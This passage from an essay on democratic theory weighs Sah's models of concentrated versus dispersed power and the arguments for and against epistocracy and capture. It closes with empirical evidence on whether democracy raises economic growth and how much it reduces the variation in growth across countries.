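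Suppose there are 50 good projects and 50 bad ones, and each manager independently approves 80 per cent of the good projects and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The last three columns give the average total benefit for different values of a good and a bad project.

| Who must approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Good +1, bad −1 | Good +1, bad −5 | Good +5, bad −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
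| One manager | 40 | 15 | 25 | −35 | 185 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 48 | 25.5 | 22.5 | −79.5 | **214.5** |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 32 | 4.5 | 27.5 | **9.5** | 155.5 |
| Two of three | 44.8 | 10.8 | **34** | −9.2 | 213.2 |

The hierarchy is the only arrangement here that avoids an overall loss when bad projects do great damage. The polyarchy does best when good projects are very valuable, because it rarely rejects one. When gains and losses are equal, a committee of three that decides by majority does better than both. This fits a later article, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, which found that organisations with pure hierarchies or polyarchies usually do worse than they could.

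A single ruler corresponds to the first row, not to the hierarchy. A constitution that requires two chambers to pass a law works like the hierarchy, even if neither chamber can command the other. A federation in which any region can try a new policy works like the polyarchy. Spreading power can therefore make a government more cautious or more adventurous, depending on whether more people gain the power to block or the power to act. Letting many people block a decision is most useful when one mistake would harm everybody, as in starting a war. It is less useful for a new way of teaching children to read, because a region that gets it wrong does limited damage and the others can copy a success.

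Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suggests that requiring many successive approvals is especially bad for unfamiliar ideas. Xerox saw a market for photocopying when almost every other large office-equipment company did not. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing options before one of them accepted it. If a single company or journal had made these decisions, both innovations might have come much later.

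Sah also explains how many approvals a committee should require. Suppose each member approves 70 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and half of all projects are good. Each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 7/3, and each rejection divides them by 7/3. If a bad project loses ten times what a good one earns, the committee should accept a project only when the odds that it is good are better than ten to one. Three more approvals than rejections give odds of about 12.7 to 1, so a committee of nine should require six approvals and a committee of 101 should require only 52.

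In the earlier account of supermajorities, a group had to require 90 per cent if each opponent stood to lose nine times what each supporter would gain. Those votes showed who would gain and who would lose, whereas the votes here are evidence about a result that everyone shares. A small margin is enough here only if the members' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same report, as Congress did in 1964, even a unanimous vote may be weak evidence.

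### One ruler or ten

Sah's argument about political power doesn't depend on groups judging well. He compares a society to a fortune divided among investment managers whose abilities differ in ways nobody can fully observe beforehand. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool, work independently and gain no advantage from managing larger sums, the expected wealth is the same however many there are. But the actual wealth varies more when fewer managers control it, and most when one does.

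The opening example of the single ruler can illustrate this. A good ruler yields 10 and a bad one loses 30, so a ruler with an 80 per cent chance of being good yields 2 on average. Suppose instead that ten officials each run a tenth of the government. Each has the same 80 per cent chance of being good, and yields 1 if good and loses 3 if bad.

| Result | One ruler | Ten officials |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 |
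| Chance of the best result (10) | 80% | 11% |
| Chance of any loss | 20% | 32% |
| Chance of losing at least 10 | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of losing 30 | 20% | 1 in 10 million |

The ten officials are more likely than the single ruler to make some loss and much less likely to achieve the best result, but they almost eliminate the risk of disaster. This is the trade-off that the cautious argument describes, and it appears here even with equal ability and no decision costs.

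A narrower spread can also raise the average. Sah considers a society whose performance collapses if its wealth falls below some threshold, as when lenders lose confidence in a country and its industries decay for years. Suppose that any loss of 20 or more causes a further loss of 20. The single ruler's average falls from 2 to −2, while that of the ten officials stays almost exactly 2. The harm from one bad dictator can therefore outweigh the gains from better coordination, which is the oldest argument for concentrated power. Sah also doubts that those gains are as large as planners have supposed, since coordination takes time and people misunderstand one another.

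Concentrated power also affects who governs next. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people make the appointments. Suppose a good manager chooses a good successor 80 per cent of the time and a bad one does so 30 per cent of the time. In the long run, 60 per cent of managers are good. If two managers each choose their own successor, both successors are good 36 per cent of the time and both are bad 16 per cent of the time. If one manager chooses both successors, these figures rise to 42 and 22 per cent.

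A defender of concentrated power can reply that a society with one ruler will choose that ruler more carefully. Sah accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism. But he points out that candidates learn to pass the tests through coaching, and that the tests change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. China, for example, selected officials by examination for centuries, at times with the emperor supervising. A larger group of officials is more likely to include some with abilities nobody thought to test for. This resembles Landemore's reason for including everyone.

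Sah offers his model to explain why dictatorships have had such different results. Admirers of strong government cite Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and South Korea under Park Chung Hee, but less often mention Uganda under Idi Amin or the many developing countries where, by Sah's account, concentrated power produced poor results. Statistical evidence is needed to establish whether growth rates really vary more under autocracy, because a model alone cannot show this.

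His result depends on independence as much as Condorcet's does. If the ten officials belong to one party and rely on the same advisers, they may all fail together. Correlation measures this tendency and is 0 for independent results and 1 for results that always match. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 16 for one ruler's results, about 5 for ten independent officials, and about 12 for ten officials with a correlation of one half between them.

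### A better average or a narrower spread

The jury theorem and the diversity theorem both support the claim that decisions by many people are better on average, but each has a condition. The jury theorem requires citizens to be right more often than wrong, and the diversity theorem requires some of them to be able to make progress where others are stuck. Plato would have denied that citizens meet either condition. His objection would not defeat Sah's argument, which does not require the ten officials to be wiser than the single ruler. On its own, Sah's argument supports only the claim that results vary less, which makes them better on average where large losses do lasting damage. The comparison of hierarchies and polyarchies does not favour dispersed power in general, since the best arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

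Sah's argument doesn't support equality either. Ten hereditary barons who independently ran separate parts of the government would protect a society from disaster as well as ten elected ministers who did the same. Conversely, citizens with equal votes may elect one president with unlimited powers, which divides the choice of ruler among many people but leaves the power to rule with one. If the voters are competent, the jury theorem gives some reason to think they will choose well, but when they choose badly, the whole government still depends on the person they chose. They must then rely on Popper's safeguard, the power to remove the president at the next election, and a president with unlimited powers may not allow an election.

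## Rule by the knowledgeable and the danger of capture

If some citizens judge political questions better than others, and a society can tell who they are, giving everyone the same vote seems to waste their ability. Supporters of epistocracy would give these citizens more power, either by making them rulers, as Plato wanted, or by giving them extra votes. They reject the first premise of the cautious argument because they think a society can tell in advance, at least roughly, who will decide well.

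### The argument for epistocracy

The argument has four steps.

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some citizens know more than others about what makes a decision good.
3. Those citizens would decide better than the electorate as a whole.
4. They should therefore have more power.

The first two steps are hard to deny. Anybody who blames a government for a famine thinks it could have decided better, and some people plainly know more than others about how famines start. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out a cruder version, in which only a small elite knows the truth about politics. The four steps require only that some know more than others. The knowledgeable need not be human, so the argument would also apply to AI systems that knew more than people did.

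Plato illustrates the argument in the *Republic* with a ship. Its owner is strong but a little deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors have never learned navigation, yet each begs him for the helm. They then drug him or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people and the sailors for politicians, and Plato argues that gaining the helm and steering well take different skills. But the analogy holds only if everyone on board wants to go to the same place and the navigator would not use his control of the ship to exploit the passengers.

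John Stuart Mill proposed a milder scheme in an 1859 pamphlet, with one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he added that even the poorest person should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and that the educated should never have enough votes to pass laws for their own benefit against everyone else. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) argues that Mill wanted to stop the largest class from controlling politics without having to persuade anyone, and that he also thought institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

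Mill's scheme also takes account of Aristotle's point against rule by a few, that even the wisest person usually decides better after hearing from others. That is a reason to include many people in the discussion, but it doesn't show that their votes should count equally, or that everyone who speaks should have a vote. Belgium tried something like Mill's scheme from 1893 to 1919, when every adult man had one vote and men with enough property or education could have up to three.

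### What voters know

Modern supporters of epistocracy rely on surveys. In 2016 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 26 per cent of American adults could name all three branches of their government. In a 2015 Kaiser Family Foundation survey, Americans guessed on average that 26 per cent of the federal budget went on foreign aid, when the correct figure was less than 1 per cent. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan uses such results to argue that most citizens know very little about politics and that many are systematically wrong.

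In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared how 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions about the economy in a 1996 survey. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreigners, more worried about technology destroying jobs, and more pessimistic about the economy. Economists might think differently because they are richer, have safer jobs or hold different political views, so Caplan estimated what people with the public's incomes, jobs and politics would believe if they had an economist's training. Most of the gap remained. He concluded that the public's mistakes tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random guesses do in the jury theorem.

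These surveys measure different things, and neither directly measures how well people vote. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia found in 2008 that people answered more political questions correctly when they received a dollar for each right answer or had a day to find it. So some apparent ignorance in surveys is a lack of effort. Voters can also manage with very little information. Lupia studied California's 1988 ballot, which had five rival proposals on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters.

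Such shortcuts don't always work. Larry Bartels (1996) used surveys from six American presidential elections to estimate how people would have voted if they had been fully informed but otherwise the same. The average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate changed by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out, but presidents seeking re-election still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Information therefore affects votes enough to decide a close election. Bartels had no measure of which candidate was better, so we can't tell from his results whether information improves votes.

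### Whether the informed would vote better

Estlund's first objection, known as the demographic objection, concerns the third step. He grants that a good education helps people govern well, but the educated may also have other traits that make them govern worse. For example, if the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, their prejudice could cancel the benefit.

Ingham and Wiens (2021), in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare this to a mistake about statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may have more heart disease than people who don't, even though the drugs help each patient, because doctors prescribe them to those already at risk. Knowledge could likewise improve each person's vote without making informed people better voters than uninformed people.

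In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 people, knowledge raises everyone's chance of voting correctly by ten percentage points. Affluent people are much more likely to have this knowledge, but they also share a mistaken belief about the question being voted on.

| Group | Number | Chance of voting correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent, pass a knowledge test | 240 | 50% |
| Affluent, fail | 60 | 40% |
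| Others, pass | 70 | 70% |
| Others, fail | 630 | 60% |

The people who pass vote correctly 54.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57.1 per cent for the whole electorate. Restricting the vote to them would therefore make the average vote worse, even though everyone votes better with knowledge than without it.

Brennan's own description of voters makes this a realistic worry. He divides citizens into "hobbits", who ignore politics, "hooligans", who follow it as biased fans follow a team, and "vulcans", who weigh evidence dispassionately. He thinks most regular voters are closer to hooligans. Learning about politics brings an ordinary person little practical benefit, so many who do it are keen partisans. A test of political knowledge would therefore admit many hooligans.

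An obvious remedy is to correct for the differences, for instance by giving extra votes to a set of graduates with the same mix of races, classes and sexes as the population. Estlund replies that this group might still differ from the population in ways that nobody can measure, such as prejudice, or that nobody has thought of. He thinks a system of rule must be justifiable on grounds that every reasonable person can accept, and that a reasonable person could suspect a hidden bias in the group. He therefore does not need to prove that the bias exists.

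This argument supports equal votes less than it may appear to. Uneducated voters can have hidden biases too, and Estlund accepts that his reasoning also rules out defending equal votes by appealing to the special insight of a disadvantaged group. Ingham and Wiens likewise conclude only that we have no reason to expect the informed to vote better on average. Someone living in an epistocracy could use the same reasoning to argue against extending the vote. If nobody can tell which electorate would judge better, the choice between them has to depend on something else.

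### Expertise and the right to rule

Estlund's second objection concerns the fourth step. Even if the knowledgeable would decide better, it doesn't follow that they have a right to rule, just as a dietitian has no right to control the meals of strangers. Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), he says that even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, that wouldn't make them everyone else's legitimate bosses, and he thinks the same is true of economists.

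Brennan agrees that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power over others (Econlib, 2011), but he thinks incompetence is enough to justify withholding power. He compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant, the defendant could rightly complain, even if nobody else had a special right to serve on the jury. Voters also impose their decisions on people who never agreed to them. Brennan therefore argues that citizens have a right to competent decision-makers, and that equal voting violates this right.

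This means the epistocrat only has to show that some voters are unfit for power, not that experts deserve it. But someone still has to decide which voters are unfit, and reasonable people can disagree about that as much as about who is wise. Courts avoid much of this difficulty because they select jurors at random and exclude few of them for incompetence. They rely on a judge, rules of evidence and a long trial to make ordinary people competent enough.

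*Authority and Expertise* gives a further reason for doubt. An expert's authority makes sense when obeying it corrects for a person's own unreliability. A patient who can't diagnose an illness can still check whether a doctor has a licence and a good record. But a citizen who can't judge economic policy may be just as bad at judging which economist to obey, especially when economists disagree. If so, obeying an expert doesn't correct for the citizen's unreliability.

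### Simulating an informed vote

One of Brennan's answers to the demographic objection, in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), is that some forms of epistocracy avoid it altogether. In his preferred scheme, which excludes nobody, each person votes, reports facts such as age, income and race, and takes a short quiz on politics. Statisticians then use Bartels's research method to estimate how the whole population would have voted if everyone had got full marks and their other characteristics had stayed the same. That estimate decides the result. Brennan calls this enlightened preference voting (*In defense of epistocracy*, 2022).

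Suppose that 300 rich people and 700 poor people vote on replacing a sales tax with an income tax.

| Group | Number | Support for the income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, pass the quiz | 200 | 30% |
| Rich, fail | 100 | 30% |
| Poor, pass | 100 | 80% |
| Poor, fail | 600 | 40% |

With equal votes, the proposal gets 41 per cent support and fails. If only those who pass the test can vote, it gets 47 per cent and still fails, because two thirds of them are rich. The simulation assumes that all the poor would vote like the poor who passed, which raises support to 65 per cent, and the proposal wins. In this case the scheme protects the poor better than their own votes do.

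The result depends on that assumption. The 100 poor people who passed may differ from the other 600 in more than knowledge. Perhaps many of them are union officials who would favour an income tax anyway. If fewer than 55 per cent of the 600 would support the proposal once informed, a fully informed electorate would reject it. Nobody can check that percentage without informing them, so Ingham and Wiens's objection to knowledge tests applies here too.

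A lottery would deal with this problem more directly. Claudio López-Guerra has proposed drawing a few thousand citizens at random, giving them time and help to study the options, and letting only them vote. Because the participants are chosen at random, the informed group should have roughly the same hidden traits as everyone else, just as randomisation produces comparable groups of patients in a drug trial. López-Guerra (2021) defends the lottery against epistocrats who prefer competency tests or Brennan's simulation. The lottery would take the vote from almost everyone, but it wouldn't favour any social group.

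Each scheme also gives some official the power to write the quiz, choose which characteristics the statisticians keep constant, or select the lottery winners' reading. Brennan suggests that citizens drawn by lot could write the quiz. That would help, but voters would also have to trust a calculation that few could check and that can produce a winner most of them voted against. The Blog of the APA (2025) argues that expert research is still largely reliable, and that the more urgent problem is that many people no longer trust it. A losing candidate could easily turn that distrust against a statistical model.

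### Removing bad rulers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper criticised Plato for expecting schools to select future leaders. People in authority tend to promote those who obey and agree with them, so if they choose their own successors, they will often exclude the independent thinkers they most need. Popper relied instead on voters' power to remove a government.

The example of the single ruler shows how much this can be worth. With a 70 per cent chance of a good ruler, who yields 10, and a 30 per cent chance of a bad one, who loses 30, the average is

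0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

If the people can remove a bad ruler early enough to cut the loss to 3, the average becomes

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1.

A society that could not remove its rulers would need to choose the right ones more than 90 per cent of the time to do as well. A fairly crude way of choosing rulers is therefore good enough if mistakes are easy to correct.

The calculation assumes that voters can recognise a bad ruler and never dismiss a good one. Suppose instead that early dismissal cuts the effect of any ruler, good or bad, to a tenth, and leave aside what the replacement does.

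| Bad rulers dismissed early | Good rulers dismissed early | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −2 |
| All | None | 6.1 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | −1.1 |

The power to dismiss rulers still provides most of its protection when voters make many mistakes, but hardly any when they dismiss rulers at random. Popper's argument therefore depends on voters' competence, though it requires less of it. Recognising that prices have doubled or that a war is going badly takes much less knowledge than designing a monetary policy or a peace treaty.

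Even this may be too optimistic. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels claim that voters punish governments for things no government controls, such as droughts and a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916. Other political scientists have re-examined the shark attacks and found little evidence that they reduced President Wilson's vote. But if voters often blame governments for bad luck, real electorates are closer to the last row of the table than Popper supposed.

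### People whom rulers overlook

Elections also affect rulers who never lose one, because they have to think about who might vote against them. Mill argued that rulers easily overlook the interests of people without power, even when they mean well. His example was the British Parliament, which had no working men in it in 1861. He doubted that its members ever looked at a question such as strikes from a worker's point of view.

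Later extensions of the vote fit this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that African Americans obtained many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Grant Miller found in 2008 that local spending on public health rose by about a third after American states gave women the vote, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Politicians acted because they expected women to care about public health, which didn't require women to pass a test on the subject.

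Mill's two proposals are in tension. The need for protection is a reason to give everyone a vote, but Mill would also give some people extra votes because of the value of knowledge. His cap on the power of the educated reconciles the proposals in theory, but the educated would be applying it to themselves.

### Bagg's argument

The political theorist Samuel Bagg (2018), in *The Power of the Multitude*, makes this danger the centre of his defence of democracy. He finds the critics of voters more convincing than the mathematical arguments for collective wisdom, and rests nothing on either. His argument has four premises:

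- Rulers and other powerful groups will often use public power to strengthen their own position.
- Any test of merit gives the people who design or apply it a tool for doing so.
- Competitive elections and votes for all deny them some of the most dangerous tools.
- Epistocracy would not improve decisions enough to make up for the added danger.

Capture is a group's use of public power for its own benefit, and Bagg (2024) has in mind cases where this harms the public. His book, *The Dispersion of Power*, develops the idea into a full theory of democracy. According to *Avoiding Capture*, Robert Jubb's review of the book, Bagg thinks people can recognise capture without first agreeing on what the public interest is. For example, when a construction firm makes huge profits from a railway it never builds, observers can ask how it got the contract.

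The second premise has strong historical support. In 1898 Louisiana adopted literacy and property requirements for voting but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, nearly all of whom were white. The number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Brennan would condemn that law too, and he accepts that people abuse every political system. But officials who later revise a test can abuse it even if its designers had good intentions.

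Even an honest test could give a government a lasting advantage. Suppose 51 per cent of 1,000 voters support the government, and 90 per cent of its supporters have finished school, compared with 70 per cent of its opponents. If it restricts the vote to people who have finished school, 459 of its supporters and 343 of its opponents remain, and its share rises to 57 per cent. A second test with the same pass rates would raise it to 63 per cent. Bagg calls this "epistemic" gerrymandering. He thinks it is more dangerous than redrawing electoral districts, because redrawing only regroups the same voters, while each new test changes who can vote. Parties would also spend heavily on coaching their supporters for the tests, and so depend more on rich donors.

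Bagg makes a similar argument against Daniel A. Bell, a political philosopher who defends a reformed version of China's system. Bell would keep local elections but choose top leaders by examination, performance and the judgment of their colleagues, with a freer press and independent bodies to check them. Bagg replies that leaders who control promotions can gradually fill those bodies with allies. Elected leaders try this too, but they know their opponents may soon hold the same powers, and an organised opposition is ready to resist them. Under Bell's system, restraint depends mostly on the leaders' moral education. Bagg suggests that Xi Jinping used an anti-corruption campaign to replace rivals before China abolished presidential term limits in 2018.

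A defender of meritocracy might point out that science successfully selects people by merit. Bagg answers that scientists largely agree on what counts as good work, that no single authority controls them, and that few of their findings affect who holds power. Politics lacks these advantages, so factions have much more to gain from distorting the standard of merit in their favor.

The fourth premise is weaker. Bagg argues that education changes votes mainly by changing which groups people identify with, and that poorly informed members of a disadvantaged group often follow leaders who understand the issues. Removing their votes would therefore remove the group's influence without improving anyone's judgment. But Bartels's estimates suggest that information itself changes many votes, even after allowing for social background. The gains from a better-informed electorate are uncertain, and Bagg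 can't show they are negligible. So his conclusion depends on giving the danger of entrenched power more weight than an uncertain gain, as the cautious argument's second premise does.

### Captured democracies

Bagg concedes that elites have already captured many democracies to a substantial degree. This casts doubt on his third premise, since elections are supposed to protect against capture.

In South Africa, the Gupta family used its friendship with President Jacob Zuma to influence cabinet appointments and obtain contracts from state companies. Newspapers had reported on the relationship for years, but Zuma's party, the African National Congress, still won 62 per cent of the vote in 2014. An official watchdog and emails leaked to journalists then exposed much more, and the party forced Zuma out in 2018. Its share of the vote fell to 40 per cent in 2024. Elections alone were a slow check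 on this influence because most voters did not see another party as a realistic choice.

Poland came closer to Bagg's account. After winning power in 2015, the Law and Justice party appointed judges to three seats on the constitutional tribunal that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled, and it put public television under government control. In 2023 it lost its majority to a coalition of opposition parties and left office. But the judges stayed, and a president allied with Law and Justice could veto the new government's laws.

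The protection failed in Venezuela. The opposition won two thirds of the seats in the 2015 parliamentary election, but a supreme court full of the government's allies blocked most of what the new assembly did. In 2024 the authorities declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results, while tallies the opposition collected from polling stations showed him losing heavily.

Capture can also skew policy towards the rich even when elections are fair. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence on what the government did. Other researchers noted that rich and middle-income Americans disagreed on only 185 of these questions, and the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. That is a small advantage, but the comparison leaves out questions that never reach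 the agenda.

These cases support a narrower version of the third premise. Universal suffrage protects people when an opposition can organise, journalists can publish, and someone independent counts the ballots. A government that removes those conditions can keep universal suffrage with little risk to its power. The cases don't favour epistocracy, because none of these governments would have found it harder to stay in power with an electorate it had chosen itself.

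Bagg doesn't think elections are enough either. He also argues that shrinking the state wouldn't solve the problem, because the rich can become wealthy enough to control a small state too. From 1897 to 1937, the United States Supreme Court repeatedly struck down labour and welfare laws that most voters wanted. Bagg regards this as capture on behalf of industrialists. His remedies include breaking up monopolies, supporting organisations such as unions that can oppose the rich, and redistributing wealth. One proposal would make very rich people prove, possibly to a jury of citizens, that they had paid a fair amount of tax.

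*Avoiding Capture* objects that Bagg focuses almost entirely on the very rich. In Northern Ireland, a religious majority could capture the state without being wealthy. Homeowners can also use planning rules against renters. Bagg says little about electoral systems, which matter in such conflicts because they affect which groups form parties and which parties must co-operate. Special rules for the rich may also weaken the principle that the law treats everyone alike, a principle that protects other groups too.

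### Experts whom the public can overrule

Democracies already give experts a great deal of power. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, argue that electing representatives is itself a form of epistocracy, since it hands decisions to people chosen for their competence. They also argue that this form escapes the usual objections. Voters choose their representatives and can replace them, so nobody has to accept a test that someone else designed.

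Central banks are a harder case, because voters don't choose central bankers. The argument for their independence is that politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that, among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The comparison doesn't prove that independence was the cause, since a public that hates inflation may demand both an independent central bank and low inflation. Turkey shows the danger of making experts too easy to dismiss. President Erdoğan removed three central bank governors in less than two years while pressing for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

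Britain tries to keep both expertise and control. The government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and the governor must explain large misses in a public letter. In an extreme emergency the Treasury can give the Bank orders, if Parliament approves. The European Central Bank is much further from voters' control. Changing its mandate requires a treaty amendment ratified by every member state, so revoking its power is hardly possible in practice, although the law allows it.

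Constitutional courts raise the problem most sharply because part of their job is to stop elected majorities. A court can't prevent a majority from rigging the next election if that majority can dismiss it at will, but a court that nobody can overrule may itself serve a faction, as Bagg thinks the Supreme Court did. Several countries compromise by requiring delay or wider agreement. German constitutional judges need two thirds of the votes in a chamber of parliament to be elected, and they serve a single term of twelve years. Canadian legislatures can override certain rights for five years at a time, so an election normally comes before they can renew the override. In the United States, reversing an 1895 ruling against the federal income tax took 18 years and a constitutional amendment.

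In the single-ruler example, dismissal was valuable because it came early. With courts and central banks, early dismissal can also do harm by destroying the independence that made the experts useful. The best delay depends on how much damage bad experts could do before anyone removed them and how much politicians would gain by removing good ones.

The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson give a general account of this division of labour in *The Priority of Democracy* (2011). Somebody has to decide which institution should do which job, check whether it is working, and change it if it isn't. Knight and Johnson think democracy should have priority in these tasks because its procedures let people challenge one another's claims about how institutions perform, including democracy itself. They don't claim that voting is the best way to make every decision. A market may be better at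 distributing bread, a court at settling a dispute and an agency at testing medicines.

In the block of flats, the owners could follow this advice by hiring a professional manager whom they could dismiss. They would avoid most of their meetings and get their boiler in an afternoon. But they would have to read the accounts, or pay an auditor whom the manager had not chosen. If they did neither, they could still dismiss her but would have no way of knowing when they should. Knight and Johnson accept a demanding version of this condition. They hold that democratic argument works well only when people can take part freely and as equals, which requires resources that many citizens don't have.

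## What the record of democracies and autocracies shows

Elections, courts and expert bodies protect some countries better than others, so a few cases can't show how much democracy protects people in general. Economists and political scientists have therefore compared many countries, mostly by growth in income per head, because figures exist for nearly all of them. Growth is a narrow measure of good government, but a collapse in income usually brings other harms. Researchers have studied average results, how widely results vary, and how fast governments act. The cautious argument for democracy could still hold if democracies did slightly worse on average, but not if they suffered disasters as often as autocracies do.

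### Average growth after democratisation

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues compiled annual figures for 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Income per head averaged $8,149 in the democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. Wealth may help democracy survive, or a capable state may produce both, so this gap doesn't show that democracy makes countries rich. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore studied what happened within countries that changed regime. Their data contain 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back.

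A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because income tends to dip in the years before a democratisation. Some recovery might have followed under any government. To allow for this, they took account of each country's income in the previous four years. Their main equation is

*y*ₜ = β*D*ₜ + γ₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + γ₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + γ₃*y*ₜ₋₃ + γ₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error.

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per head, and *D* is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 if it isn't. The country effect absorbs lasting features such as geography, and the year effect absorbs worldwide events. The estimate of β means that democracy adds about 0.79 per cent to income in the first year. The four γ terms add up to 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over to the next, and the total builds towards

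0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 per cent.

The commonly quoted figure of 20 per cent is a rounding of this long-run estimate, which has a margin of error from about 7 to 35 per cent. After 25 years the gain is 17 per cent, or 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results from other methods. One used the fact that countries often democratise in regional waves, so a country may democratise for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects.

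The main weakness is the assumption that countries that democratise would otherwise have grown like countries with similar recent incomes that don't. Rising education, for example, might both lead people to demand elections and speed up economic growth even without them. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed each country its own long-term trend, the estimated long-run gain fell to 6.1 per cent, a result they report in a footnote.

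Other economists have reworked the same data. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected for biases that arise when a model has very many parameters, and found a substantially larger long-run effect. Most later changes to the analysis make the estimated effect smaller. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10 per cent across 61 countries that had changed regime. The estimates based on regional waves lost statistical significance when he left out between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations, while his own remained significant until he had left out at least a third.

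Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, questioned the assumption that worldwide technical progress helps all countries equally. When they let some countries benefit more than others, the estimated effect of democracy shrank and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Only about half of the countries in their data changed regime, which makes the effect hard to estimate precisely, so this result is not evidence that the effect is zero.

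*Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) compares countries that changed regime with similar countries that did not, and follows them for ten years. Growth improved only weakly after democratisation, although Acemoglu and colleagues' equation predicts a gain of about 10 per cent within ten years, almost half of the long-run gain. Countries that went from democracy to autocracy suffered persistent losses.

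*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021), however, finds that more democratic countries grew more slowly between 2001 and 2019. It tries to isolate the effect of democracy by using historical conditions that shaped countries' institutions, such as population density in the 1500s and European settlers' death rates from disease. This works only if those conditions affect modern growth through democracy alone. They could also affect it in many other ways, such as through health or trade, so the result is weak evidence that democracy caused the slower growth.

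*Does democracy cause growth* (2019), a statistical survey of earlier research, finds that democracy has a positive effect on growth, even after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. The effect is about a third as large as that of human capital (people's education and skills), and it differs between regions and decades. But Knutsen (2026) notes in *Business case for democracy* that a few recent studies find faster development in autocracies. A gain of 20 per cent is therefore towards the high end of what the evidence supports, while a large average loss from democracy is harder to reconcile with the evidence.

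### How much one leader matters

Averages leave out the risk of disaster. In Sah's model, that risk is greater when power is concentrated. His argument assumes that a country's results depend heavily on who rules it.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a new leader arrives may have little to do with the leader. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash, however, is largely a matter of chance. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more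 around these deaths than at other times.

Growth did change more, in some countries for the better and in others for the worse. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where the leader faced few constraints. This directly supports the idea that an autocracy's results depend on a single person's abilities and aims.

The contrast with democracies is less certain than it looks, because only 22 of the leaders who died led democracies, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect. The method also can't show whether autocrats are good or bad for growth on average, only that replacing one with another affects it.

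### Booms and collapses

Income estimates going back to 1800 allow a more direct comparison of how widely growth varies. The table below treats each country in each decade as one case. A country counts as a democracy if it began the decade with competitive elections and at least half of its adults had the vote.

| Growth in income per head | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth, 1800–2009 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
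| Standard deviation, 1800–2009 | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Standard deviation, 1990–2009 | 2.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Decades of decline, 1990–2009 | 11 of 154 | 41 of 145 |
| Decades of growth above 10% a year, 1990–2009 | 1 of 154 | 8 of 145 |

Growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies in every period except 1900 to 1939, when the First World War and the Great Depression hit several democracies hard. Sah's model predicts this greater variation among autocracies.

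Part of the difference has other causes. Autocracies tend to be poorer, and growth in poor countries varies more under any government. Many also depend on oil or minerals, whose prices swing sharply, or have been through wars. But autocracies still have more volatile growth after allowing for armed conflict and income from oil and minerals. The difference also appears within countries as they become more or less democratic, but it is only about a third as large as the difference between countries, so lasting national differences explain much of the gap in the table but not all of it.

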